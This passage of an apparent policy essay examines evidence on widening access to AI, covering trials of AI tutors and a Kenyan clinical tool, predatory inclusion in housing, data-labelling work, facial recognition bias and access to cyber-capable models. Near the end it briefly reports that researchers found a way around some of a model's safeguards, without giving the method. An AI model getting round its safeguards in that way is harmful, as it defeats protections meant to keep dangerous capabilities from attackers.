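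The pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions in the autumn term of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The classes differed only in what they used during practice. Some used their textbooks and notes. Others used OpenAI's GPT-4 through a plain chat window on a laptop. The rest used the same model with instructions that the researchers had written with the teachers' help. This version had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and it gave hints but not answers.

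In practice, the textbook classes averaged 28 out of 100. Classes using the plain chatbot scored about 14 points higher, and those using the hint-giving chatbot about 36 points higher. In the exam, the textbook classes averaged 32. The classes that had practised with the plain chatbot scored about 5 points (17%) lower, and those that had practised with the hint-giving one scored about the same as the textbook classes.

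The plain chatbot answered correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?" But they concluded that its errors were a smaller problem than pupils relying on it instead of thinking through the practice problems themselves. Pupils misjudged the effects of both chatbots. Those with the plain one did not believe they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving one believed they had done significantly better in the exam.

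Bastani and colleagues gave the exam in the same session as the practice, so they measured what pupils learned that day. They did not test how much pupils remembered months later, or whether pupils would learn to use a chatbot more wisely over a year.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), found a large learning gain from an after-school programme at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks in June and July 2024, first-year senior secondary pupils, typically aged 15, came to a computer lab twice a week. They worked in pairs on English topics from the curriculum, using Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. Teachers set the opening prompt and kept pupils on task. About half of eligible pupils volunteered, and a lottery decided which volunteers got a place.

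Pupils with a place in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and about 0.24 higher on the English part. They also scored 0.21 higher on the end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the programme had. This last result is the most persuasive because the schools ran the exam themselves and did not build it around the sessions.

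Pupils who lost the lottery got no extra sessions, so the trial measured the combined effect of the chatbot and up to 18 hours of extra supervised English. It did not test what the same hours with a teacher and a worksheet would have done. Only 422 of the 657 lottery winners and 337 of the 671 losers sat the final test. De Simone and colleagues checked how far the missing pupils could have distorted the result, and the effect stayed positive, but it shrank to 0.16 when they left out one large school.

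The projected gain of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations over a full year deserves little weight. It assumes that every further session would add as much as the earlier ones, and it is far larger than the gain of roughly 0.3 from good one-to-one tutoring by people.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and its partner Fab AI, describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. The AI sessions replaced ordinary lessons, which avoided the problem of extra hours. For about eight weeks in late 2025, half the classes used a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks guiding questions in half of their weekly maths lessons. Pupils shared a device in pairs, and teachers planned and led the lessons. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro until mid-November, then Gemini 3.0 Pro.

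The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, but the margin of error ran from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google makes the product, although it hired an outside firm to write the tests and registered its analysis plan in advance. The trial had no follow-up after the lessons ended and did not compare Gemini with other software on the same devices, so some of the gain may have come from the devices or the pair work.

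The pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The effect was about 0.2 larger for each standard deviation a pupil started above the average. If that relationship is linear, a pupil who started about 1.3 standard deviations below average would have gained nothing. De Simone and colleagues found the same pattern in Nigeria, where stronger pupils and those from better-off homes gained more. Giving all pupils equal access to the tool may therefore widen the gap in learning.

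The longest trial had the most modest result. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. They randomly chose grades in each school to use Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the online learning service Khan Academy, in the daily remedial maths sessions that struggling pupils already attended. Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in 2023, after getting early access to GPT-4, and designed it to coach pupils without giving answers. The other grades continued their usual sessions, often using practice software without a chatbot.

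Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what pupils gain from the same practice site without AI, according to separate studies that Oreopoulos and Low cite. The gains could therefore have come from the site alone. Oreopoulos and Low did not randomly assign any pupils to the site without the tutor, so they could not test this directly. Pupils also hardly used the tutor. Although 96% tried it at least once, the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

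The table puts the school trials on one scale. The Turkish figures are conversions of the exam results.

| Trial | What the comparison pupils had | AI model or tool | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, plain chatbot (Bastani and colleagues) | Textbooks and notes in the same sessions | GPT-4 | About −0.2 |
| Turkey, hints only | Textbooks and notes in the same sessions | GPT-4 | About 0 |
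| Nigeria (De Simone and colleagues) | No extra sessions | Copilot, on GPT-4 | +0.31 |
| Sierra Leone (Google) | Ordinary maths lessons | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | +0.26 |
| Tennessee (Oreopoulos and Low) | Usual remedial sessions | Khanmigo | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |

Governments have gone ahead without waiting for more evidence. Estonia's AI Leap programme planned to give AI learning tools to 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers from September 2025, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. Euronews (2026) puts the two-year target at 48,000 pupils and 6,700 teachers, and lists preventing "lazy AI use" among the aims. The programme's designers seem to have taken the Turkish findings seriously, since the pupils' app responds with questions instead of answers.

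The learning app opened to all the pupils in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts and just under half of those used the app each week, according to Apolitical's case study *AI Leap*. Fewer than one in five of the planned 20,000 were therefore using it weekly, though two months is early. The case study gave no learning results, which were due later in 2026. In November, Eurydice, the EU's education information network, reported that the programme was expanding across general and vocational schools. The ministry had announced the move into vocational schools at the launch, so the expansion did not depend on the findings.

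### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers provide most primary care in Kenya. They train for three years and intern for one, and often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check their work. As the clinician types notes into the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must view the advice after a red signal before they can continue, but they still make every decision.

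Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, had an AI decision-support tool. In a sample of 5,666 visits, 108 physicians rated the notes without knowing which group they came from, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Devex's commentary on the study's reception, *Africa's AI health moment is here*, describes the study as having "felt like a turning point" for people in global development.

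But the physicians judged the notes and never saw the patients. A tool that reminds clinicians to write things down will improve notes even if it doesn't improve care. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked at OpenAI or Penda.

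*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which measured patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which still used GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

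Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers allowed for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. It is plausible that the adjustment would reverse the direction of the result, because the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. At one clinic, the AI group saw 1,088 patients and the other group saw 401. In absolute terms, the adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

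As in the first study, the notes improved, and experts were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate. Antibiotic prescribing for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure did not change. The tool cost about four US cents per patient, and patients in the group with the tool spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts judged 4.2% of them somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, and found no serious harm caused by the tool.

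Better notes did not clearly lead to better health. Most primary care patients recover anyway, which leaves little room for improvement that a trial of this size could detect. Agweyu and colleagues add that Penda already audited its clinicians closely, so the tool might do more in weaker clinics, and that nobody pushed clinicians to use it. Clinicians fully followed the red alerts in only 19.5% of the reviewed cases, and the experts considered most decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. In the earlier study, managers had coached clinicians and shown them how they compared with colleagues, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% before this campaign to 13% during it.

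### The cost of waiting

Supporters of giving people AI now can fairly reply that trials take time and that the delay harms people without a teacher or doctor. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, examined an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. She said she would normally have missed it and sent the child home, and she credited the AI tool that checks her work. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

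The Kenyan trial cannot show that she was wrong, because cases like this are rare. Agweyu and colleagues cite a calculation that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital stays. Sub-Saharan Africa also clearly needs help, with about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD's mostly rich member countries.

Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year. If they all resembled the visits in the trial, and the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000, a year without it would lead to roughly 2,000 avoidable failures. At the end of the trial's range most favourable to the tool, the figure would be 5,200. At the least favourable end, the delay would prevent 400 failures. This is a good argument for starting now, since the tool costs four cents and a clinician can overrule it.

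A trial need not delay access for long. Enrolment in the Kenyan trial took less than three months, and half the clinicians had the tool throughout. Analysis and publication took up most of the time before the results appeared in June 2026. Where there are not enough tablets or trained staff for everyone at once, choosing who goes first by lottery adds no overall delay, and the results can help the organizers decide whether to continue. Giving everyone the tool at once removes the comparison group, which is hard to recreate later.

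The argument is weaker for tools that may do harm that users cannot see. The Turkish pupils who learned less did not realize it, so a school that handed out plain chatbots and then asked pupils for their opinion would have received positive answers. Waiting also does less harm when a tool has no benefit. Twenty Latin American and Caribbean countries gave pupils almost 10 million laptops from 2006 to 2012, according to Cueto and colleagues. If the results were like Peru's, a delay of a few years would have done those pupils little harm and left money for something else.

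The evidence also leaves out people who have no teacher or doctor at all, the group that advocates of wider access invoke. In all of these AI trials, a trained adult was present when the tool was used. The Nigerian trial has the right comparison for people whose alternative is nothing, since pupils without a place got nothing extra, but even there a teacher ran the sessions. A chatbot that a child or a patient uses alone might still be far better than nothing, but these trials neither support that nor rule it out.

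### What decides whether access helps

The design of the tool mattered a great deal in Turkey, where the same model did harm with one set of instructions and none with another. Khanmigo also withheld answers, but most pupils ignored it, so hints alone are not enough. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller maths-practice experiment. Its most encouraging results came on a delayed test, when the AI was part of a routine that required pupils to master each exercise, but even those gains were only marginally significant.

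Newer models will not necessarily fix this. The AI in these trials was at least a year old by the end of 2026, and GPT-4 was much older. Better models make fewer mistakes, but mistakes did not hold back the pupils in Turkey or Tennessee, or the clinicians in Kenya who left sound advice unused. A more accurate chatbot may even tempt pupils to rely on it too much. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 review that pools many university studies, found no significant difference between model versions, but the two it names, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, are old. A newer model might do better if it detected when a pupil was stuck and offered help unasked, but that would depend on its design as much as its ability.

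Supervision probably helps, but the trials cannot prove it because none compared the same tool with and without a teacher. The best evidence is indirect. The two large gains in schools came from lessons that teachers led. In Peru, where most teachers barely changed how they taught, the laptops did not improve exam results.

The benefit also depends on what the tool replaces. In Nigeria it replaced an afternoon without lessons, and almost any supervised study would be better than that. In Turkey it replaced practice that was already working, so pupils had more to lose. The same reasoning applies to staff. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial in which an AI assistant helped human tutors, and the pupils of the least experienced tutors gained most. Access will tend to do the most good where the alternative is worst, which is a reason to start with the people who have least. But a good result compared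 with an afternoon without lessons does not show that a tool can replace a lesson, and a ministry short of money may be tempted to use it that way.

Whether the gains have to outlast the tool depends on the setting. A clinic can benefit from AI Consult indefinitely without its clinicians learning anything, as long as it keeps paying and the system keeps running. The clinicians did seem to learn. The share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among those with the tool and barely changed among the others. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance could weaken clinicians' skills, but neither Kenyan study tested this by removing the tool. In schools the gains do need to last, because pupils will sit exams and do much of their later thinking without the tool. The useful measure is therefore their score some months after the last session, which the trials in Turkey,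 Nigeria and Sierra Leone did not collect.

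## When being included is itself the harm

The trials in schools and clinics tested whether a tool helped the people who got it. But a product can work as intended and still leave its new users worse off because of what they must pay, sign or give up to get it. Housing is a well-documented case. For decades, American lenders and federal officials kept most Black families out of the market for good mortgages. When officials opened it, many of the new buyers lost their homes.

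### Two kinds of bad inclusion

Seamster and Charron-Chénier (2017), in *Predatory Inclusion and Education Debt*, describe predatory inclusion as a process in which lenders offer Black households services they need, but on exploitative terms that limit or wipe out the long-term benefit. In survey data from 2001 to 2013, racial gaps in most kinds of debt peaked in 2007 and then returned to their levels before the financial crisis. But education debt kept growing for Black households relative to White ones, and differences in education level did not explain the growth.

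Richard Heeks, who studies technology in poorer countries, introduced the term "adverse digital incorporation" in 2022. He adapted it from research on chronic poverty, where scholars had seen that people could stay poor whether they joined a market or were shut out of it. Heeks defines it as inclusion in a digital system that lets a better-placed group extract disproportionate value from the work or resources of a weaker one. In one of his examples, the resource was knowledge. A project funded by the US aid agency recorded how the Shuar people of Ecuador used hundreds of local plants as medicine. The records went to the US National Cancer Institute, which put them in a closed system for drug companies.

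In predatory inclusion the newcomers are customers, and the damage comes through the terms of sale. In adverse incorporation they are usually the source of the value, as workers or as suppliers of data. The two also differ in what one has to compare them with. A family that loses its savings in a foreclosure would have done better to go on renting. Someone who earns a dollar an hour labelling pictures may well be better off than without the job, and Heeks accepts this. His complaint is about who takes most of the value, so the harm often appears only by comparison with a fairer deal. (Sometimes it is worse than that, as when the work itself causes trauma that the pay does not cover.)

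| | What the group gets | Its role | Compared with being left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exclusion | Nothing | Outsider | The same |
| Predatory inclusion | Something valuable, on damaging terms | Buyer or borrower | Often worse off |
| Adverse incorporation | Some income or service | Worker or source of data | Often better off, with a small share of the value |

Anyone who measures only who has access will record both kinds of inclusion as progress.

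### Home loans in the United States

Until the late 1960s, federal housing policy favoured White buyers in the suburbs and largely confined Black families to run-down rented housing in the cities, a practice known as redlining. After several summers of urban unrest, Congress passed the Housing and Urban Development Act of 1968. Under Section 235, the government covered part of a lower-income buyer's monthly mortgage payment and insured the loan.

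The insurance was supposed to overcome lenders' reluctance to lend to Black buyers. In *Race for Profit*, a history of the period's housing programmes, Taylor (2019) argues that it gave the industry an incentive to exploit them. The government repaid lenders even after a foreclosure, so they had little reason to care whether a buyer could afford the house or whether it was sound. According to Shelterforce's *The Age of Predatory Inclusion* (2020), a review of the book, the industry wanted poor Black buyers partly because they were "likely to fall behind on their payments". The New Republic's *A Dream of Homeownership, Undermined* describes a buyer named Jeminson who moved in to find water running down the walls, rats in the basement and no furnace. Her realtor had bought the house two months earlier for less than half what she paid, and had only repainted it. By the end of the 1970s, Taylor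 writes, the programmes had led to tens of thousands of foreclosures in Black communities.

*The American Dream and the Urban Crisis*, another review of the book, from the African American Intellectual History Society, calls the subsidized mortgages a "democratization of credit" behind which the old speculation continued in a new form. In AI policy, too, "democratization" implies that wider access is a benefit.

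Official reports from the time give a more mixed account. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Home Ownership for Lower Income Families* (1971) examined Section 235 in Denver, Little Rock, Philadelphia and St. Louis. In all four cities, minority families made up a larger share of participants than of the population, and the commission wrote that on this measure alone the programme was a success. But white buyers mostly got new houses in the suburbs, while minority buyers mostly got older, cheaper ones in the central city, which also brought them smaller subsidies. Brokers often showed a buyer only one house, take it or leave it. The federal agency appraised the houses, but an official explained that the appraisal was meant to reassure the lender, not the buyer.

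The commission also found that most of the houses were of good quality and better than the buyers' previous homes. Four years later, the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, estimated in *Weaknesses in Administration of the Program to Correct Defects in Housing* (1975) that 24% of the new houses and 39% of the existing ones insured by November 1970 had defects. It also checked 101 houses that the housing department had paid to repair. The repairs had taken 298 days on average, and 73% of the houses still had defects that had been approved for repair but not properly fixed. So a majority of buyers probably got a sound house, while a large minority, disproportionately Black, went into debt for a bad one. "Predatory inclusion" is a fair name for what happened to that minority, but it would be wrong to say that the programme as a whole left its buyers worse off.

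Unequal mortgage terms continued after the programme ended. *What Drives Racial and Ethnic Differences in High-Cost Mortgages?* (Bayer, Ferreira and Ross, 2018) examines home purchases in seven metropolitan areas from 2004 to 2007. With credit scores and other risk factors held constant, Black buyers were 103% more likely than White buyers to get a high-cost mortgage, and Hispanic buyers were 78% more likely. Over half of the difference arose because Black and Hispanic buyers borrowed more often from lenders whose loans had higher foreclosure rates.

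Colony Ridge, a developer, sold plots of land north of Houston, largely to Hispanic buyers, and lent them the money itself. The US government sued it in December 2023. In the complaint, the Justice Department said the company had started foreclosure on at least 30% of its plots within three years of sale. Nationally, 2.1% of home loans made in 2019 fell 60 days behind within three years. Borrowers fall behind before a lender forecloses, so the gap would be even wider if both figures measured the same thing. But Colony Ridge did not check its buyers' credit, as ordinary home lenders do, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was due to its loan terms and how much to its customers' poverty.

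The case ended in 2026 without a trial. The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures $68M Settlement* lists $48 million for drainage and other infrastructure and $20 million for law enforcement. ProPublica reported that the settlement included nothing for buyers who had lost their plots. The company admitted no wrongdoing. *Judge Slams $68M DOJ Deal As He Ends Colony Ridge Suit* (Martínez, 2026) quotes the judge as saying that the deal "bears little relationship" to the original claims, and reports that he acknowledged the court had only allegations before it, not evidence.

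### The people who label the data

AI developers need people to tag images, transcribe speech, rate answers and filter out violent material. Much of this work goes to poorer countries through websites that pay by the task or through outsourcing firms.

Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025), in *Data Work in Egypt*, surveyed several hundred Egyptians who do such tasks online. They earned $1.22 an hour on average, slightly above the national average of $1.01. Raymond and colleagues stress that the average monthly income of $58.76 is less than half the minimum wage, but this is a poor measure of the rate of pay, because respondents worked only about 12 hours a week and nearly half had another job. The stronger evidence concerns their dependence on the income. About 83% did the work mainly out of financial necessity, and three in four relied on it to pay their bills. Yet income varied widely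 from month to month, and nearly half the respondents had earned under $30 in the previous month.

Heeks's definition depends on how the value is divided, so low pay alone does not meet it. Nobody in the survey knew what the clients earned from the labelled data. One worker said that a task paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad. That would be good evidence of a lopsided split if it were typical, but it is one person's account. Another said the platform banned workers who complained together about a pay cut. That is closer to what Heeks treats as the root cause, which is that one side controls the system and the other can only accept its terms or leave.

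Conditions at outsourcing firms look worse. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine et al., 2025) identifies 17 major firms operating across 43 African countries, mostly for North American and European clients. The 81 workers who answered its questionnaire described short contracts, routine overwork, psychological stress and pay below national averages. The paper also cites a *Time* investigation that found workers in Kenya earned under two dollars an hour for sorting disturbing text to help train ChatGPT. Five of the paper's eight authors belong to the African Content Moderators Union and designed the questionnaire to serve its campaigns, so the respondents may be unhappier than most such workers, which would affect their reports of stress more than their reports of contract length.

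*"AI Is African Intelligence"* (Koebler, March 2026) reports that the Data Labelers Association, a workers' group in Kenya, has been campaigning for better treatment. Data labeling work already reaches most of Africa, so access to it doesn't need widening, and the dispute is over its terms.

### Facial recognition

Arguments about facial recognition usually begin with *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and China's Face++ that classify a person's sex from a photograph. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit a year or so later, all three companies' programs had improved, and Microsoft's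 error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5%.

Those figures are now out of date, and they concern guessing a person's sex, not recognizing who the person is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the main official tester of recognition algorithms, reported on 189 of them in 2019. Many wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were White. The gap varied widely between algorithms, and some of the most accurate showed hardly any.

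Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search the Police National Database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. The laboratory searched for people who were not in the database and counted how often the software returned a match anyway. At one setting, the software returned false matches for 0.04% of White subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, including 9.9% of Black women. The Home Office said that it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. A stricter setting on the old software also narrowed the gap. The Guardian reported that police chiefs adopted this setting but then returned to the old one, because the stricter setting cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

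One response to such results is to make the software equally accurate for everyone, with more varied training photographs and better testing. Another is to ask whether police should use it at all, as the programmer Nabil Hassein did in his 2017 essay *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*. He argued that Black people had no reason to help build a tool that would make it easier for the state to watch them.

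Equal accuracy is a good goal if the use is good. When someone unlocks a phone with their face, correct recognition helps them, and software that fails on dark skin denies that benefit to dark-skinned people. When police identify a murderer from a photograph, correct recognition hurts the murderer and protects other people. When police identify people who attended a lawful protest, correct recognition hurts those people and protects nobody, so anyone the software fails to recognize is better off. Improving accuracy for Black faces would then spread the harm more evenly but also increase it. Calling the accuracy gap an injustice to the people whom the software recognizes badly assumes that recognition is worth having, which is the benefit premise again.

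Even if facial recognition software had the same error rate for every skin colour, the number of innocent people flagged would depend as much on where police point the cameras as on how accurate the software is. Suppose it wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. If police scan 100,000 faces in one district and 400,000 in another, it will flag about 10 innocent people in the first and 40 in the second.

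Supporters of the accuracy work can defend it without approving of police use. Police already use facial recognition software and show no sign of giving it up, and a wrong match can put an innocent person in a cell. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after the software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a shop's video. Someone who wants a ban can also want fewer such arrests while the campaign goes on. That is a sound reason to fix the software, but fixing it also weakens the case for a ban, because many people object to police facial recognition mainly for its racist mistakes and will stop objecting once it makes fewer.

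The test results don't count against every use either. London's Metropolitan Police credits its live facial recognition cameras with over 900 arrests in the year to September 2025, and some of those arrested were wanted for serious violence. Whether to use the cameras depends on questions that accuracy tests can't settle: which offences justify a search, who is on the watchlist, what happens to everyone else's image, and who can stop the police if they break the rules.

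### Choosing a bad deal knowingly

It is somewhat condescending to tell people that their inclusion harms them. Jeminson and the Egyptian data workers are adults who accepted an offer. Colony Ridge defends itself with this argument. ProPublica quotes its spokesman on the "path to land ownership" that it offered without credit checks, and the company told the court that risk-averse banks reject its customers. Nathalie Martin, a law professor who studies high-cost loans, told ProPublica that predatory lenders commonly justify themselves this way. That is no doubt true, but a self-serving argument can still hold for some customers.

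Pidoux and colleagues provide better support for it. The workers they studied do not reject data work itself. They want recognition for their skills and better conditions. An outsider who tried to end the work for their sake would act against their stated wishes.

Measures meant to protect people from harmful inclusion can also exclude them again. In January 1971 George Romney, the US housing secretary, responded to the abuses in Section 235 by suspending its subsidies for existing houses, which minority families mostly bought. He kept the subsidies for new houses, which went mainly to White families. The Civil Rights Commission objected that the suspension did the most harm to the people the abuses had hurt.

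The objection has limits, though. If someone accepts an offer, that is evidence that they thought it better than their alternatives, but not that they would have agreed to terms they didn't know about, or that the alternatives were decent. To judge a particular case, one would want to find out what people knew when they agreed, what they would lose by leaving, and what else was open to them.

The Colony Ridge settlement may produce some evidence on the first of these. The government alleged that the company misled buyers about flooding and about whether plots had utilities. The settlement requires accurate disclosures before a sale and, as ProPublica reported, lets buyers withdraw without penalty within two months. If few buyers withdraw after seeing their plot, that will support the company's claim that people knowingly choose its terms. Many withdrawals would suggest that earlier buyers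 had not understood what they were getting.

Leaving costs far more in the housing case than in the data case. Maria Acevedo told ProPublica that she borrowed $40,000 for a half-acre plot at Colony Ridge and spent another $60,000 preparing it, then lost it to foreclosure although she was making her payments. Egyptian data workers can quit at any time, and many move easily between platforms. They may forfeit some money (one described a platform that held earnings for 39 days), but nothing like a life's savings. So even if the terms are equally bad in both cases, the responses should differ. Where leaving is ruinous, there is a good case for forbidding the worst contracts, because people won't get a second chance to use what they learned from the first.

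The workers' alternatives are harder to assess. In the Egyptian survey, 21% of the women and 10% of the men had no other job. A ban on poorly paid data work would take away their best option, so raising the pay is the better remedy. Whether that would work depends on the clients. Pidoux and colleagues note that firms often choose locations by labour cost, so higher pay in one country might send the work to another. They also cite research in which conditions at outsourcing firms improved when clients demanded it. A trial that raised pay for some contracts and tracked where the work went would help to answer these questions, as would following up people who applied for data work and did not get it.

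Police facial recognition does not fit this pattern, because individuals do not choose it and can avoid it only by staying away from the cameras. The objection that critics are overriding people's choices therefore fails unless the public has actually chosen the cameras. Residents of the most heavily scanned districts might well want them, particularly if they suffer the most crime, and it would be paternalistic to assume otherwise. The relevant evidence is whether residents still want the cameras after learning the error rates and the rules on stored images, whether they have any power to have them removed, and whether ordinary policing would have caught the same suspects.

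## Reasons for wider access that do not depend on a net benefit

Residents can ask for a say over police cameras without believing that the cameras do any good, and some may want a vote so that they can take the cameras down. A tenant can likewise want the same AI as her landlord without assuming that wider access is a net benefit. Disproving that assumption would not defeat either request.

Four arguments for wider access do not depend on a net benefit. The parity argument is that others already have the tool, so the rest of us need it to protect ourselves. The dispersal argument is that power over AI is safer with many holders than with few. The scrutiny argument is that outsiders must be able to examine systems that affect them. The self-government argument is that people should decide about AI whether or not it is good. All four have premises that could be false, and they support different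 kinds of access.

### Parity

This example has two sides that can harm each other, such as hostile states or the attackers and defenders of a computer network. Each side either has an AI tool or does not. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| | B has the tool | B goes without |
|---|---|---|
| A has the tool | A 2, B 2 | A 4, B 0 |
| A goes without | A 0, B 4 | A 3, B 3 |

A is better off getting the tool whether B has it (2 instead of 0) or not (4 instead of 3), and the same is true for B. So both get the tool and score 2 each, although both would prefer that neither had it, which would give them 3 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

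A side that lacks the tool while its rival has it is right to want it. But the two scores add up to 4 whether one side has the tool or both do, so sharing it only moves 2 points from the stronger side to the weaker. As with the two groups of a hundred people, the weaker side would do even better if the stronger side lost the tool, scoring 3 instead of 2. The argument therefore supports sharing only if the tool can't be withheld from everyone.

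The weaker side can have reason to prefer sharing even if withholding the tool from everyone is possible. Suppose an attempt to withhold it works with probability *p*, and that if it fails, only the other side gets the tool. The weaker side's expected score is then 3*p* from the attempt, compared with a certain 2 from sharing, so it should prefer sharing whenever *p* is below two-thirds. If being defenceless is a disaster that scores −10 instead of 0, it should prefer sharing unless the attempt is more than 92% likely to work. For someone who cares equally about both sides, the attempt can't turn out worse than sharing with the original scores, because the total is 6 if it works and 4 if it fails.

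Another assumption of the game is that the tool is bad for the two sides together. Some tools help people defend themselves more than they help anyone attack, and both sides might score above 3 if both had such a tool. That would be a good reason to share it, but as a net-benefit argument, it would need evidence of the benefit.

### Cyber defence in 2026

AI models that are good at finding software flaws help both the people who fix the flaws and the people who exploit them. In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), its plan for "democratizing" AI-powered cyber defence, OpenAI argues that advanced cyber capabilities will "almost certainly" become available around the world because techniques spread and competitors and open-source alternatives catch up. Criminals will use whatever they can get, so OpenAI thinks it is a mistake to limit such models to a very small number of approved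 partners.

OpenAI, though, proposes unequal access. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, ordinary users get models with the standard safeguards, while people and organizations that pass checks get models that refuse less. The requirements are stricter for more powerful models and can include proof of identity, legal declarations and monitoring. OpenAI can later downgrade or remove a user's access. In terms of the game, it wants defenders to score 4 for as long as possible. This is consistent if screening keeps attackers off OpenAI's models while similar models take time to spread, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how long that spread will take. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months between open-weight and closed models, which is a rough guide.

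OpenAI also writes that it is "confident" AI can tip the balance towards defence, for example through faster patching and better detection. If so, the prisoner's dilemma doesn't apply and wider access would be a net benefit. But this doesn't follow from the claim that the capability will spread, and OpenAI offers no measurements to support it.

Anthropic, a rival developer, was more restrictive. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected government and technology partners so they could find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. On 9 June it released Mythos 5, again to a small group of partners, through Project Glasswing. The same day it released Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public.

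Three days later, on the evening of Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them, including federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. At that point, Anthropic was still negotiating to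 extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones.

These events test whether anyone could withhold the capability. Anthropic reported that eight other models, including some of its own older and smaller ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. The parity argument therefore holds for that capability. The order took a tool from defenders, while attackers still had substitutes. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, makes the general point that restricting one model does not contain a capability.

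The tests provide much less evidence about the rarer abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If that was true in June, Anthropic could withhold those abilities from attackers at least for a while, and was already doing so by choosing its partners. The premise can therefore be true of a common capability and false of a rare one in the same month, or even in the same underlying model.

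About 100 security leaders signed an open letter against the order. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* quotes their complaint that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". That is in tension with Anthropic's defence that the capability was widely available elsewhere. If the substitutes were just as good, defenders lost little, and if the lost models were much better, attackers lost something valuable too. Moderate versions of both claims can be true, since a model can be better overall without being better at the task in the report.

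The order may also have increased the number of developers with strong models. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Zhipu AI launched its model GLM-5.2, citing the ban as proof that people could not rely on American models. Zhipu's shares rose 33%. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries seeing the United States cut off access have a strong incentive to build their own models.

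### Who counts as a defender, and who decides

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 organizations that had joined the company's programme. Eight were banks or asset managers, such as JPMorgan Chase and BlackRock, and the rest were technology and security firms. None was a hospital, a school district or a water company. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for using its models, and the first recipients were four security firms.

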